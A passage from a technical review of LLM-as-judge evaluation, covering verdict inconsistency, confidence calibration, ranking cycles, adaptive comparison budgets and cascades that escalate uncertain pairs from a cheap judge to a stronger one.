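In the web application results, GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on about 15% to 17% of pairs when the candidates swapped places, depending on the prompt. Across the judges Li and colleagues examined, such pairs were no more likely to be ties than wins or losses, so a reversal doesn't suggest that the candidates are equally good. A person can therefore often settle these pairs, which supports sending them to human review.

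The judge's confidence is another possible trigger. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared three measures of it on 490 pairs: a 1-to-5 rating, the judge's token probabilities, and a probability the judge wrote down. The study gives calibration figures only for the two kinds of probability. When the token probabilities gave answer A an average 98% chance of being better, A was better 61% of the time. When the written probabilities averaged 88%, A was better 76% of the time.

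The written probabilities were better calibrated overall, but they carried little information in the middle of the range. In the bands from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.8, A was better in 41%, 53% and 46% of pairs, respectively. An evaluator using this judge might escalate every pair in these bands and keep only the more extreme verdicts. Jung and colleagues found that a judge's stated confidence separated right from wrong verdicts less well than the judge's own probability, so the choice between the two measures needs testing on each judge.

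### Cycles

Judging only the close pairs can create a cycle even if the pairwise judge never contradicts itself. Suppose a list ranks A, B and C in that order, with small margins between neighbours. The gate sends A–B and B–C to the pairwise judge but keeps the list's order for A–C, which has a larger margin. If the judge prefers B to A and C to B, then A beats C, C beats B and B beats A.

The obvious remedy is to judge A and C head to head too. If C wins, the order is C, B, A. If A wins, the cycle remains, and the evaluator can treat the three as tied or send them to a person.

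When every pair has a verdict, an evaluator can count the cycles of three from the number of wins w for each of the n candidates:

number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

Suppose eight candidates have 7, 5, 5, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. The formula gives 56 − 55 = 1 cycle, which is among the three candidates with five wins. On the consistency scale described earlier, the judge scores 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would average 14 cycles and a score of 0.30.

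A judge that produces few cycles isn't necessarily reliable. Pokharel and colleagues had three small open models decide which of two households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. Llama produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen produced the most on three of them, yet its final rankings changed the least between runs on all four. Neither measure shows whether a ranking is correct. A judge that always picks the longer answer can have no cycles and give the same ranking every time.

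Pokharel and colleagues show that in a model with equally spaced candidates, cycles become rarer as the list grows, because most pairs in a long list are far apart. In their data, however, the share of triples that formed cycles stayed about the same. They had made the shorter lists by sampling candidates at random from the full set, which leaves the expected share unchanged, so we can't tell from this result whether the cycles came from close candidates. It does mean that a small random sample is enough to estimate how often a judge produces cycles.

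### Contradictions involving ties and scores

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for a second kind of inconsistency, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. With GPT-4o as the judge, 11.7% of groups of four answers and 24.3% of groups of five contained either this or a cycle, mostly because of ties.

A contradiction of this kind needn't be a mistake. If three answers are worth 70, 72 and 74 points and a judge can't detect differences below 3 points, it will correctly report that neighbours tie and that the third beats the first. The evaluator should keep the third ranked above the first and report the second as close to both.

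Other ties are products of the procedure. The baseline in *TrustJudge* recorded a tie whenever the judge's two orders disagreed. The proposed alternative adds up the probabilities of each outcome over both orders:

| | A better | Tie | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B shown first | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Sum | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

In this invented case, the baseline records a tie, while the sum favours A. Summing extends the averaging in the JEV study to judges that can call ties. A's lead is small, so a gate could still send the pair to a person.

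With GPT-4o, adding the probabilities cut the share of inconsistent groups of four from 11.7% to 2.8%. Calling fewer ties tends to reduce contradictions between ties whether or not the verdicts improve, so accuracy is the better test. Accuracy rose from 78.7% to 81.5% with GPT-4o and from 80.4% to 81.6% with Llama 3.1 70B.

A model's scores can also conflict with its pairwise verdicts, as GPT-4o's did on 28.0% of pairs when it scored on a 5-point scale. This figure includes pairs where the scores tied and the comparison picked a winner. Those verdicts often improve on the tie. In the best-of-N study, GPT-5's comparisons of such pairs were right far more often than chance. The conflict is more serious when the lower-scored answer wins the comparison, and that is a reason to use another judge.

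### Merging the verdicts into the ranking

The simplest way to use a pairwise verdict is to swap two neighbours in the list when the lower-ranked one wins. This works for isolated pairs, but it doesn't resolve conflicting verdicts or account for some pairs having more verdicts than others. The Bradley-Terry model handles both by fitting one set of strengths to all the verdicts.

Suppose a judge compares each pair among A, B and C four times. A beats B three times, B beats C three times, and A and C each beat the other twice. The best-fitting strengths are 0.34 for A, 0 for B and −0.34 for C.

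| Pair | Observed wins for the first | Fitted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 58% |
| B against C | 75% | 58% |
| A against C | 50% | 67% |

A and C drew their matches against each other, but the model ranks A higher because A did better against B than C did. When every pair has the same number of verdicts, as here, the model gives the same order as counting wins. The model is more useful when some pairs have more verdicts than others.

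A gated evaluation judges too few pairs for the basic model. In the earlier example with eight candidates, only A–B and D–E went to the pairwise judge, so those verdicts can't place A relative to D. B also won every time, which gives it an infinite strength relative to A. Wijaya and colleagues solve both problems by starting from a first-stage estimate θ(i) for each candidate and choosing the values s(i) that minimise

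Σ weight × −log(probability of the verdict) + λ Σ (s(i) − θ(i))²

The first sum penalises values that make the observed verdicts unlikely, and the second penalises moving away from the first-stage estimates. A higher λ gives those estimates more weight.

Suppose A scores 72 and B scores 71 in a list, each with a standard error of 2 points, and a candidate that is 2 points better wins 73% of comparisons. If the errors are normally distributed, one full-weight verdict for B changes the scores to 71.2 for A and 71.8 for B, which reverses their order. If A led by 5 points instead, one verdict for B would cut the lead to 2.1 points, and B would need three to move ahead. A tie can count as half a win for each, which pulls their scores together.

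The weights need testing too. In simulated drug searches where the stronger judge was right 75% of the time, Wijaya and colleagues found the most top molecules when they gave its verdicts a weight of about 10. Performance fell when they raised that weight to 100, or when they gave the cheaper judge's verdicts a weight above 0.1. The stronger judge's verdicts should therefore count for much more, but not so much that a single wrong one decides the order.

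The model also treats every verdict as independent evidence. Two verdicts from the same AI judge share many of its errors, even when it sees the candidates in opposite orders. Counting them separately would make the ranking look more certain than it is, so it is safer to combine them into one verdict before fitting the model.

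## Simulations of which comparisons to make next

A gate based on margin or confidence is applied to each pair separately. An evaluator with a fixed budget can instead use all the results so far to estimate which further judgment would most improve the final choice. Researchers mostly study this in simulation because they need to know the candidates' true quality to measure how good the choice was, and they need many runs to average out luck.

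### A close pair that isn't worth comparing

An evaluator might want to keep the best four of the eight answers in the earlier example, which had average scores of 88, 87, 80, 72, 71, 60, 52 and 41. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points, two answers one point apart have a 41% chance of being in the wrong order. A and B are one point apart, and so are D and E, so a gate would escalate both pairs or neither.

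A perfectly accurate comparison of D and E is worth 1.24 points, the average gain from keeping the better of the two instead of always keeping D. A comparison of A and B is worth nothing, because both stay in the top four whichever wins. If the evaluator wanted only the best answer, comparing A and B would be useful but comparing D and E would not.

*Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) shows that any wrong choice of the top k reverses at least one pair with one candidate inside the true top k and one outside. There are k(n − k) such pairs, or 16 of the 28 in this example, and most of the 16 aren't close.

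### Combining ratings with comparisons

In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi turn this idea into a method for small budgets. They assume that each candidate i has a single hidden quality θ(i), which determines both kinds of judgment:

P(comparison favours i over j) = Φ(β₁(θ(i) − θ(j)))

P(rating of i is a thumbs-up) = Φ(β₀(θ(i) − θ₀))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, θ₀ is the quality at which a thumbs-up becomes more likely than not, and a higher β means a more reliable judgment. In the main simulations, a comparison of two random candidates is right 85% of the time. This falls to 67% when the two differ in quality by about a third of a standard deviation.

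Since both kinds of judgment depend on the same qualities, the evaluator can combine them into one set of estimates. A judgment can also change the estimates of candidates it didn't involve. If A has beaten B and C has beaten D, a win for B over C raises A's estimate and lowers D's.

The aim is to minimise the expected opportunity cost, which is the total quality of the true best k minus that of the chosen k, averaged over the remaining uncertainty. Maximising the chance of choosing exactly the right set would instead count a trivial mistake as heavily as a serious one.

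Finding the best sequence of judgments is intractable because each result changes which judgment should come next. A common shortcut, the knowledge gradient, picks the judgment that would help most if the evaluation ended immediately afterwards. It can get stuck because a single yes-or-no answer moves the estimates by a limited amount. If no single answer could change the chosen set, the knowledge gradient assigns every judgment a value of zero, even when a few answers together could change the set.

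Goldberger and Rudi therefore use a different measure for most of the budget. They set a cutoff q so that the expected number of candidates above it is k, and calculate the mismatch loss:

Σ over chosen candidates E[max(q − θ(i), 0)] + Σ over the others E[max(θ(i) − q, 0)]

The first sum is how far the chosen candidates are expected to fall short of the cutoff, and the second is how far the rejected ones are expected to exceed it. In the example, q is 71.5. D and E contribute 0.96 points each and the other six almost nothing. The total of 1.93 is higher than the expected opportunity cost of 1.24 because the mismatch loss is an upper bound on that cost.

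At each step, the method picks the rating or comparison that it expects to lower this loss most per unit of cost by reducing uncertainty. A judgment can be useful even before it can change the chosen set, because it helps identify which candidates are near the cutoff.

A fixed cutoff would favour ratings unfairly because ratings, unlike comparisons, carry information about the candidates' average quality. That information doesn't help identify the top k, since raising every candidate's quality by the same amount leaves the top k unchanged. Goldberger and Rudi therefore let the cutoff move with the candidates' qualities, especially those of candidates near it.

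Near the end of the budget there are few later judgments to prepare for, so the method switches to the knowledge gradient. The evaluator picks the switching point by simulating the whole process beforehand. With 40 candidates and two places, the evaluator would switch after 95% of the budget using this procedure. Switching at 80% would have been better, but by less than 1%.

Goldberger and Rudi simulated 24 configurations with 10 to 160 candidates, running each 1,000 times. The budget was 4 units per candidate. A rating used 1 unit, and a comparison used 2 or 3.

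| Alternative | Expected opportunity cost compared with the full method |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 1.3 to 15.9 times as high |
| RateRank, an earlier short-sighted method (up to 40 candidates) | 1.7 to 12 times as high |
| Knowledge gradient, using the new rule when stuck | higher in 23 of 24 configurations, by up to 281% |
| Ratings for half the budget, then comparisons | higher in 22 of 24 configurations, by up to 29% |

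In the last row, a simple switch from ratings to comparisons kept much of the benefit, which is encouraging for a design with fixed stages. However, that version still chose each candidate or pair adaptively.

Whether the ratings help depends on how much a comparison costs. When a comparison cost 2 units, using comparisons alone did about as well as mixing the two. Raising the cost to 3 units increased the expected opportunity cost by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone, and by 43% to 88% with the mix. If an AI judge rates and a person compares, the difference in cost is far larger, which strengthens the case for a cheap first stage.

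Human reviewers often receive work in batches, so the evaluator can't always wait for each result. In three configurations, splitting the budget into 32 batches raised the expected opportunity cost by 5% to 8%, and splitting it into four batches raised it by 31% to 145%.

### Repeating the noisiest scores

Extra calls can also go towards scoring the same answers again. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives the next call to the answer with the highest σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of its scores and n is the number of calls it has had. Each answer's share of the calls ends up proportional to the variance of its scores.

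Suppose an evaluator has 100 calls to divide among ten answers, nine with a score variance of 0.1 and one with 1.1. If each answer gets ten calls, the noisy answer's average score has a standard error of 0.33. The rule gives the noisy answer 55 calls and the others 5 each, so every average has a standard error of 0.14.

For K answers and B calls, the largest error in any average score is at most

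√(2 · Σσ² · ln(2K/δ) / B)

with probability at least 1 − δ. This assumes the evaluator knows the variances. The practical version starts by scoring every answer the same number of times, then applies the rule using a cautiously high estimate of each variance.

Saha and colleagues tested it on 1,000 replies from HelpSteer2. They collected 30 scores per reply on each of four qualities from two small models, and each simulated call drew one of these scores. With 50,000 calls, the largest error was 16% to 36% lower than with equal allocation.

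They also say that the method needs about half as many calls as equal allocation for the same error. That holds in four of their eight comparisons. In the other four, the method's largest error with 50,000 calls was 6% to 22% higher than that of equal allocation with 100,000 calls.

These budgets are far larger than most gated evaluations would use. The initial equal scoring alone took 20,164 calls, or about 20 per reply. When Saha and colleagues roughly halved the initial scoring, the advantage over equal allocation had disappeared by 50,000 calls.

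The rule also doesn't take the ranking into account. If H, the worst of the eight answers in the example, had the noisiest scores, it would get the most calls, even though no plausible score would put it in the top four. Saha and colleagues suggest focusing on cases near a decision boundary in future work. *LLM-as-an-Improver* already does this.

### When to stop and call a tie

Some pairs would use up all the available comparisons if the evaluator continued until it was certain. Goldberger and Rudi's paper on pairwise comparisons gives a theoretical minimum for the expected number of comparisons. For two candidates and a 5% chance of error, the minimum is roughly 23 if the better one wins 75% of comparisons, and roughly 600 if it wins 55%. The formula is exact only for very small error rates, but the difference shows why an evaluator needs a rule for when to stop without picking a winner.

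Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, provide one for ranking language models on benchmarks with graded scores, including scores from AI judges. Each model has an estimated ability and a standard error (SE). The confidence that i is better than j is one minus the probability of reversal described earlier:

Φ((ability of i − ability of j) / √(SE(i)² + SE(j)²))

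The method keeps testing models that are next to each other in the ranking until confidence in their order reaches 95%. It favours models that are cheap to run and have uncertain estimates, and it picks questions whose difficulty is close to each model's ability. When the budget runs out, it reports the unresolved pairs as ties.

Balkır and colleagues simulated this method using stored scores from five datasets, ranking four models at a time with a budget of about 20 questions per model. Kendall's rank correlation with the full evaluation averaged 0.75, compared with 0.62 for random questions with the same budget. The method used about 2% of the questions, but estimating each question's difficulty first requires full evaluations of other models. The savings make up for that initial work after about 70 models.

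The method called 51% of pairs ties, while the full evaluation left only 26% tied. It caught 94% of the true ties (its recall), but only 45% of the ties it declared were true (its precision). When it ranked a pair, it was right 99% of the time. A pair it called a tie was therefore slightly more likely to have a real difference that the budget was too small to reveal than to be truly tied. This supports judging such pairs again, though nearly half of that work would go to pairs that the full evaluation couldn't separate.

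Like most of the statistical guarantees, the 95% confidence applies to single pairs. A list of eight has seven pairs of neighbours, and if each had an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 30%.

### Ordering long lists

*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* simulates a much larger task, ranking 1,000 texts by how biased their language is. The texts have true scores from 1 to 1,000, and the simulated judge is right 80% of the time when two texts differ by 90 points. The noise formula implies that the judge is right about 55% of the time when they differ by 10 points. Some runs also shift the judge's view of 50 or 200 texts by 200 points.

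| Scheme | Cost in pairwise calls | Rank correlation with true order |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds of lists of 10 | 1,500 | 0.93 |
| Pairwise, 24 rounds, pruned after round 8 | 4,759 | 0.89 |
| Pairwise, 24 rounds | 12,000 | 0.92 |

A list of 10 counts as five pairwise calls, because it contains five times as many texts, but it implies 45 comparisons. The 300 lists therefore supplied 13,500 comparisons, more than full pairwise judging did, while counting as an eighth as many calls. The noise formula depends only on the difference between two texts, so it doesn't account for a judge finding ten texts harder to handle than two. In a test with real judgments, though, lists were almost as accurate as pairs. GPT-5 nano sorted news sentences into biased and unbiased with 78.4% accuracy using lists and 79.6% using pairs.

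The pruned scheme drops texts from both ends of the ranking after each round and keeps comparing those in the middle. This is a sensible way to order the whole collection with fewer comparisons, but it doesn't suit an evaluator looking for the best few texts, because it stops comparing the ones at the top.

Sorting can also reduce the number of comparisons. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, introduced PAIRS, a method based on merge sort. It repeatedly merges two sorted lists by comparing the best remaining candidate in each. Sorting eight candidates this way takes at most 17 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and sorting sixteen takes at most 49 instead of 120. When a judgment is uncertain, PAIRS continues with both possible orders and later drops the less likely rankings.

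Liu and colleagues tested their method, PAIRS, with real AI judges. On sets of 16 summaries, the simplest version, which always follows the judge's preference, matched Elo ratings from random pairs with about 30% as many comparisons. Keeping both possible rankings of a pair open raised GPT-3.5-turbo's correlation with human ratings of coherence from 0.35 to 0.42, but made no difference with GPT-4-turbo. PAIRS relies on transitivity, so if A beats B and B beats C, it may never compare A with C. When the judge is uncertain, PAIRS searches more rankings with the same judge, whereas a cascade would bring in a better judge.

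*Realm* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a later method for search results, concentrates on the top k. It gives each document an estimated relevance and an uncertainty, then picks the least uncertain document as a pivot and has a language model compare it with the others in small groups. It uses the model's probabilities to update the estimates, discards documents below a split point near the pivot, and repeats the process on the rest.

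Realm needed 76.5 calls to Flan-T5-XXL per query on average to find the top 10 of 100 documents, compared with 130.1 for a method based on heapsort, and its results were slightly better. Without the uncertainty estimates, Realm needed about 50% more calls and its results were worse.

Realm failed with LLaMA3-8B, which chose the first option in 85.6% of a balanced set of two-way choices. Realm's more sophisticated way of updating its estimates couldn't make up for such strong position bias. On one of the two test collections, its final ranking scored 49.6 out of 100 for the quality of the top ten, below the 50.6 of the keyword search that had supplied the documents.

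### Where real judges differ from simulated ones

Most of these methods treat each new judgment as independent evidence, but AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that n such judges are worth is

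n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives 2.2 for the nine judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. A method that counted nine votes as independent would halt far too early, with a standard error about half as large as it should be.

Asking one model repeatedly has the same problem. The usual formula for the accuracy of a majority vote assumes that the votes are independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), its predictions for single-model juries were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 9.3 on another. Allowing for correlation between votes cut these errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points.

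Some judges also return the same verdict every time, as JEV did in its 96 repeat requests. Repeating a call to such a judge adds no information, and the judge's consistency can change which method works best. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, designed a rule that focuses comparisons near the top-k cutoff. It beat standard adaptive methods when the judge's verdicts were fixed, but lost that advantage when the verdicts varied.

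Assuming a single quality scale causes a different problem, because a judge's preferences may mix quality with something else. Suppose a long answer beats a short one as often as it would if it were 2 points better. It could be 2 points better, or it could be 1 point better and gain the other point from the judge's bias towards length. Xu and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons can separate these explanations if each answer appears in only one form; more comparisons only measure the combined 2 points more precisely.

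The researchers tested this by having real AI judges look for the best five of 30 answers, some of which contained elaboration that added no content. With Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary ranking found half of the best five, and more comparisons didn't help. Correcting for elaboration raised the share to 82%. But the correction assumes that elaboration and quality are unrelated, and they had built the test to make that true. On two existing datasets, the same kind of correction made the rankings worse.

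Goldberger and Rudi tested their method when some of its assumptions were wrong, such as when evaluators differed in accuracy or in how readily they gave a thumbs-up. In 16 of 18 cases, the expected opportunity cost was between 9% lower and 27% higher than with the right assumptions. The largest increases, 41% with 80 candidates and 74% with 160, came when evaluators were *more* accurate than assumed. The method became overconfident about good candidates after a few thumbs-up and started comparing them before it had rated enough of the others. Goldberger and Rudi did not test evaluators who shared a preference for the wrong candidates.

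Adaptive methods can increase the harm from a wrong model, because they gather most of their data where the model is uncertain. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) simulates counting how many of 100 replies would usually get the top score from a judge. With a flexible model of the scores, adaptive allocation was as accurate as equal allocation with 81% to 88% fewer calls, and its 90% intervals contained the true count in at least 98% of runs. With a more restrictive model, the intervals contained the true count in only 13% to 23% of runs.

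Trusted labels can reveal some of these failures. Xu and colleagues used them to decide whether to correct a given judge for a given bias on a given task. With at least ten labelled answers, no harmful correction passed the check in 6,000 trials. The trials weren't all independent, so the researchers conclude only that the true rate is at most 6%.

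## Escalation between AI judges, replayed and run live

Most tests of a cascade are replays. Researchers run both judges on every case, store the verdicts, and work out afterwards what the cascade would have returned at each threshold. They can then compare many thresholds and add a random-escalation control without running the judges again. But if they pick the best threshold on the same cases they use to report its accuracy, part of that accuracy is due to chance.

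Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, measured how much the results change when the threshold is tested on claims that weren't used to choose it. They replayed a cascade from JEV to GPT-6 on 495 claims, with the judges deciding whether a document supports each claim. Choosing and testing the threshold on all 495 claims gave a balanced accuracy, which weights supported and unsupported claims equally, of 75.8% at $1.62 per 1,000 claims. When they repeatedly chose the threshold on four-fifths of the claims and tested it on the rest, balanced accuracy averaged 74.1% and the cost rose to $2.92. The sample was too small to produce a consistent threshold. In 1,000 attempts, they chose 0.80, which escalates 17% of claims, 669 times and the strictest option, which escalates 65%, 253 times. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*,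 used 2,100 decisions and found almost no difference between the two procedures.

Researchers can avoid this problem by freezing the threshold, which means choosing it on separate labelled cases before looking at the test results. The test can still be a replay. In a live run, the system calls the fallback only when the gate escalates, so researchers can also measure delays, actual fees and failed calls.

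### A frozen threshold for JEV

Li and colleagues used all three methods. If JEV's confidence, averaged over both orders, falls below the threshold, GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict.

They chose the threshold on 96 labelled pairs, 64 from RewardBench and 32 from JudgeBench. They picked 0.9, the lowest value on a fixed list that kept the cascade within two points of GPT-6's accuracy, and applied it unchanged to 1,610 new pairs.

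| Pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee compared with GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |

Overall, the cascade scored 0.9 points above GPT-6 (95% interval 0.2 to 1.7) at 41% of GPT-6's fee, but that result depends on the mix of pairs. In an earlier version of the study, which used 510 of these pairs, more than half of them from JudgeBench, the same cascade scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 at 57% of the fee. An evaluator whose comparisons are mostly hard should expect results closer to the JudgeBench row.

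The gate works on these benchmarks because GPT-6's advantage is almost entirely on judgments where JEV is unsure. Li and colleagues checked this on 4,850 judgments, which also included decisions about whether evidence supports an answer. On the 3,744 judgments where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. On the other 1,106, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%.

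Wrong labels may account for part of the cascade's lead over GPT-6 on RewardBench. In a subset of 400 RewardBench pairs, there were 29 where only one of JEV and GPT-6 matched the label: JEV on 12 and GPT-6 on 17. A member of the research team then judged these 29 pairs without seeing the labels or the AI verdicts, and an author settled the doubtful ones. They sided with JEV on only 5 and with GPT-6 on 17, and found no clear winner on the other 7.

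The researchers also reran the frozen cascade live on the 510 pairs from the earlier version. It made the same choice to accept or escalate as the replay on 98.6% of pairs. Its accuracy was again 92.5%, and it cost 57.2% of GPT-6's fee, compared with 56.8% in the replay. Replays can evidently estimate accuracy and cost well when the judges and workload stay the same. In the live run, which also recorded timings, the median delay was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 alone, but escalated pairs took 2.50 seconds because they went through both judges.

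The rule for choosing the threshold worked less well with other judges. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the fallback, the rule gave a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade scored 4.8 points below GPT-5.6 Sol alone on JudgeBench. With GPT-6 as the fallback, the cascade scored 4.4 points below GPT-6 alone on JudgeBench when Gemini 3 Flash was the first stage, and 7.4 points below when GPT-OSS 120B was. All three cascades had stayed within two points of their fallbacks on the 96 labelled pairs, but only 32 of those pairs came from JudgeBench.

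### Choosing the threshold from about 100 labels

Li and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter rule. For each labelled pair, let d be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the fallback is right, and 0 otherwise. The first rule required the average of d to be at least −0.02. The lower-bound rule requires

average of d − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of labelled pairs. The evaluator uses the lowest threshold that passes, or escalates everything if none does.

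In one case with 100 labelled pairs, a threshold of 0.9 scored exactly two points below GPT-6, so it passed the first rule. It failed the second because its lower bound was −4.3 points, which is what two losses and no gains would give. A threshold of 0.95 lost no points and passed both rules. With 100 labels, a threshold with one loss and no gains would also fail the second rule, because its lower bound would be −2.6 points.

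To see how often each rule fails, the researchers drew 2,000 random sets of labelled pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench and tested the chosen thresholds on the remaining pairs. With the first rule, the cascade lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws, however many labels it used. The lower-bound rule cut this to about 5% with 96 labels. Setting a separate threshold for each benchmark cut it to 0.6%, at a median cost of 34% of GPT-6's fee.

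These rates come from resampling two familiar benchmarks, and the rule offers no guarantee. If the labelled pairs contain no losses or gains, s is zero and the threshold passes as if the true loss were known to be zero. But a cascade that loses 3% of pairs would show no losses in 100 labels about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). Ruling out a loss rate of 2% with 95% confidence takes 149 labels without a loss. The exact binomial test that Jung and colleagues use accounts for the uncertainty that remains when a sample shows no losses.

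### The live test on new workloads

Li and colleagues then tested the whole procedure on two workloads where they expected JEV to be weak. They fixed the protocol before making any calls. The workloads were 500 pairs from PPE, a benchmark that pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, and 270 new JudgeBench pairs. They applied the lower-bound rule to 100 pairs from each workload, which gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, then ran the cascade live on the remaining 570 pairs. Afterwards, they also had GPT-6 judge the pairs that JEV had settled, to compare the two judges.

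| Pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee compared with GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| JudgeBench (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| All (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, with a 95% interval of 0.7 points either way, and cut the fee by a quarter, from $16.6 to $12.5 per 1,000 pairs. It was hardly any faster, with a median delay of 1.87 seconds compared with 1.91.

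A threshold of 0.9 on both workloads would have saved about $2.30 more per 1,000 pairs but reduced accuracy by 0.5 points, which is about five more errors. If that estimate is right, the looser threshold is worthwhile only when an error costs less than about $0.43. The procedure handled a weak first stage well, mainly by escalating most of the pairs.

### Confident mistakes

A gate can't catch a mistake that the first stage makes confidently, and misleading style causes such mistakes in JEV. RM-Bench contains each answer in three styles, from concise text to detailed text with formatting. JEV chose correctly on 85.4% of pairs when both answers had the same style, but on only 76.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%.

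JEV's confidence was also less useful on these pairs. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong 7.9% of the time, compared with 3.0% when the styles matched. A cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would score one point below GPT-6. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would close the gap but escalate 76% of the pairs.

Results are worse on reference-free prose. JEV's confidence was uninformative there, as described earlier, and the other judges did no better. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels on 54.0% and 56.0% of the answers, with average confidences of 0.94 and 0.96, so escalating to either would achieve little even with a perfect gate.

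JEV's confidence was also less reliable on pairs that tested whether an answer followed explicit formatting rules. In the live test, its AUROC was only 0.57 on these pairs, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 on the other PPE pairs.

### Errors that both judges make

Rao and Callison-Burch reached a less favourable conclusion about JEV as a first stage. Their judges graded single outputs against written criteria instead of choosing between two answers. They used 5,003 combinations of an output and a criterion, in nine sets drawn from seven benchmarks, and compared JEV with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three models from their makers' faster and cheaper tiers.

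To measure shared errors, the researchers took JEV's 12 most confident mistakes from each of the seven sets that mostly used rating scales. The three other judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. Some agreement would happen anyway, because strict judges often give the same low rating. The researchers therefore calculated how often each judge gave that wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and the same human label. At those rates, independent errors would have produced 50.3% agreement.

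Shared errors limit what a cascade can gain, because it can beat its fallback only by keeping correct first-stage verdicts on comparisons the fallback would get wrong. On each rating-scale set, the best JEV-first cascade kept at most 14 such verdicts.

Rao and Callison-Burch replayed their cascades with thresholds chosen either on the test data or on a separate half of it. They compared each cascade with the best single judge, which could be one of the language models or JEV.

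| How the language models judged | Threshold chosen on test data | Threshold chosen on separate data |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion at a time | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| All criteria at once | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| One at a time, high reasoning effort | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| One at a time, higher-priced models | 1.7 | 1.3 |

*Largest gain of any JEV-first cascade over the best single judge, in percentage points. In the last row, the best judge could come from either price tier.*

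These are the best results from nine sets. In the main runs, with thresholds chosen on separate data, the cascade did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine. The savings were more reliable, with a cascade matching the best language model for less than half its cost on seven sets.

The researchers repeated the analysis with Perplexity's Decider, an open model that also returns probabilities without text. The language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. On ELLIPSE, a set of learners' essays, a cascade that started with the Decider beat its fallback by 17.4 points, but the fallback was poor at this task. When the Decider was used alone and gave a score instead of choosing a labelled level, it beat the cascades by at least 3.7 points, even when their threshold was chosen on the test data.

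Some of the shared errors may come from uncertain labels. Of JEV's 72 confident errors on sets with several human raters, 62 were on cases where the raters had disagreed. But the judges also repeated JEV's answer on some cases where the raters were unanimous, so rater disagreement can't explain all the shared errors.

### When the gate adds little

If the first judge is close to guessing, almost none of its verdicts are worth keeping, so a confidence gate has little use. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) tested CLM, an open model that chooses between answers using numerical representations of the text. Across four tests, CLM was right on only 47.5% to 59.3% of pairs, while the fallback, Qwen3-32B, was right on 61.5% to 86.8%.

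CLM's confidence was between 24 and 40 points too high before correction. One adjustment, fitted on separate data, reduced the average calibration error to at most 6.2 points on each benchmark, but it did not make the judge more useful. A gate set to keep 97% of the fallback's accuracy on the calibration data escalated 92.3% to 100% of cases on the test data. On RM-Bench, the gate's accuracy was 74.1%, slightly below the 74.9% for random escalation.

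The CLM results also show that swapping the order of the answers can miss a judge's mistakes. CLM scores each answer independently of its position, so swapping them changed its verdict in only 0.02% of cases. A gate that escalated only contradictory verdicts would have accepted nearly all of CLM's mistakes.

In the claim-verification study, the first-stage judge, JEV, was competent, and the fallback, GPT-6, was hardly any better. JEV had a balanced accuracy of 73.3% at $0.05 per 1,000 claims, and GPT-6 had 73.8% at $8.93. The cascade reached 74.1% at $2.92. Randomly escalating a similar share of claims cost $2.81, and Do Rosario and Atef couldn't distinguish the accuracy of random escalation from GPT-6's. Escalating by confidence beat random escalation at all six rates they tried, by 0.7 to 2.5 points, but only one of these gains fell outside the range that random draws produced.

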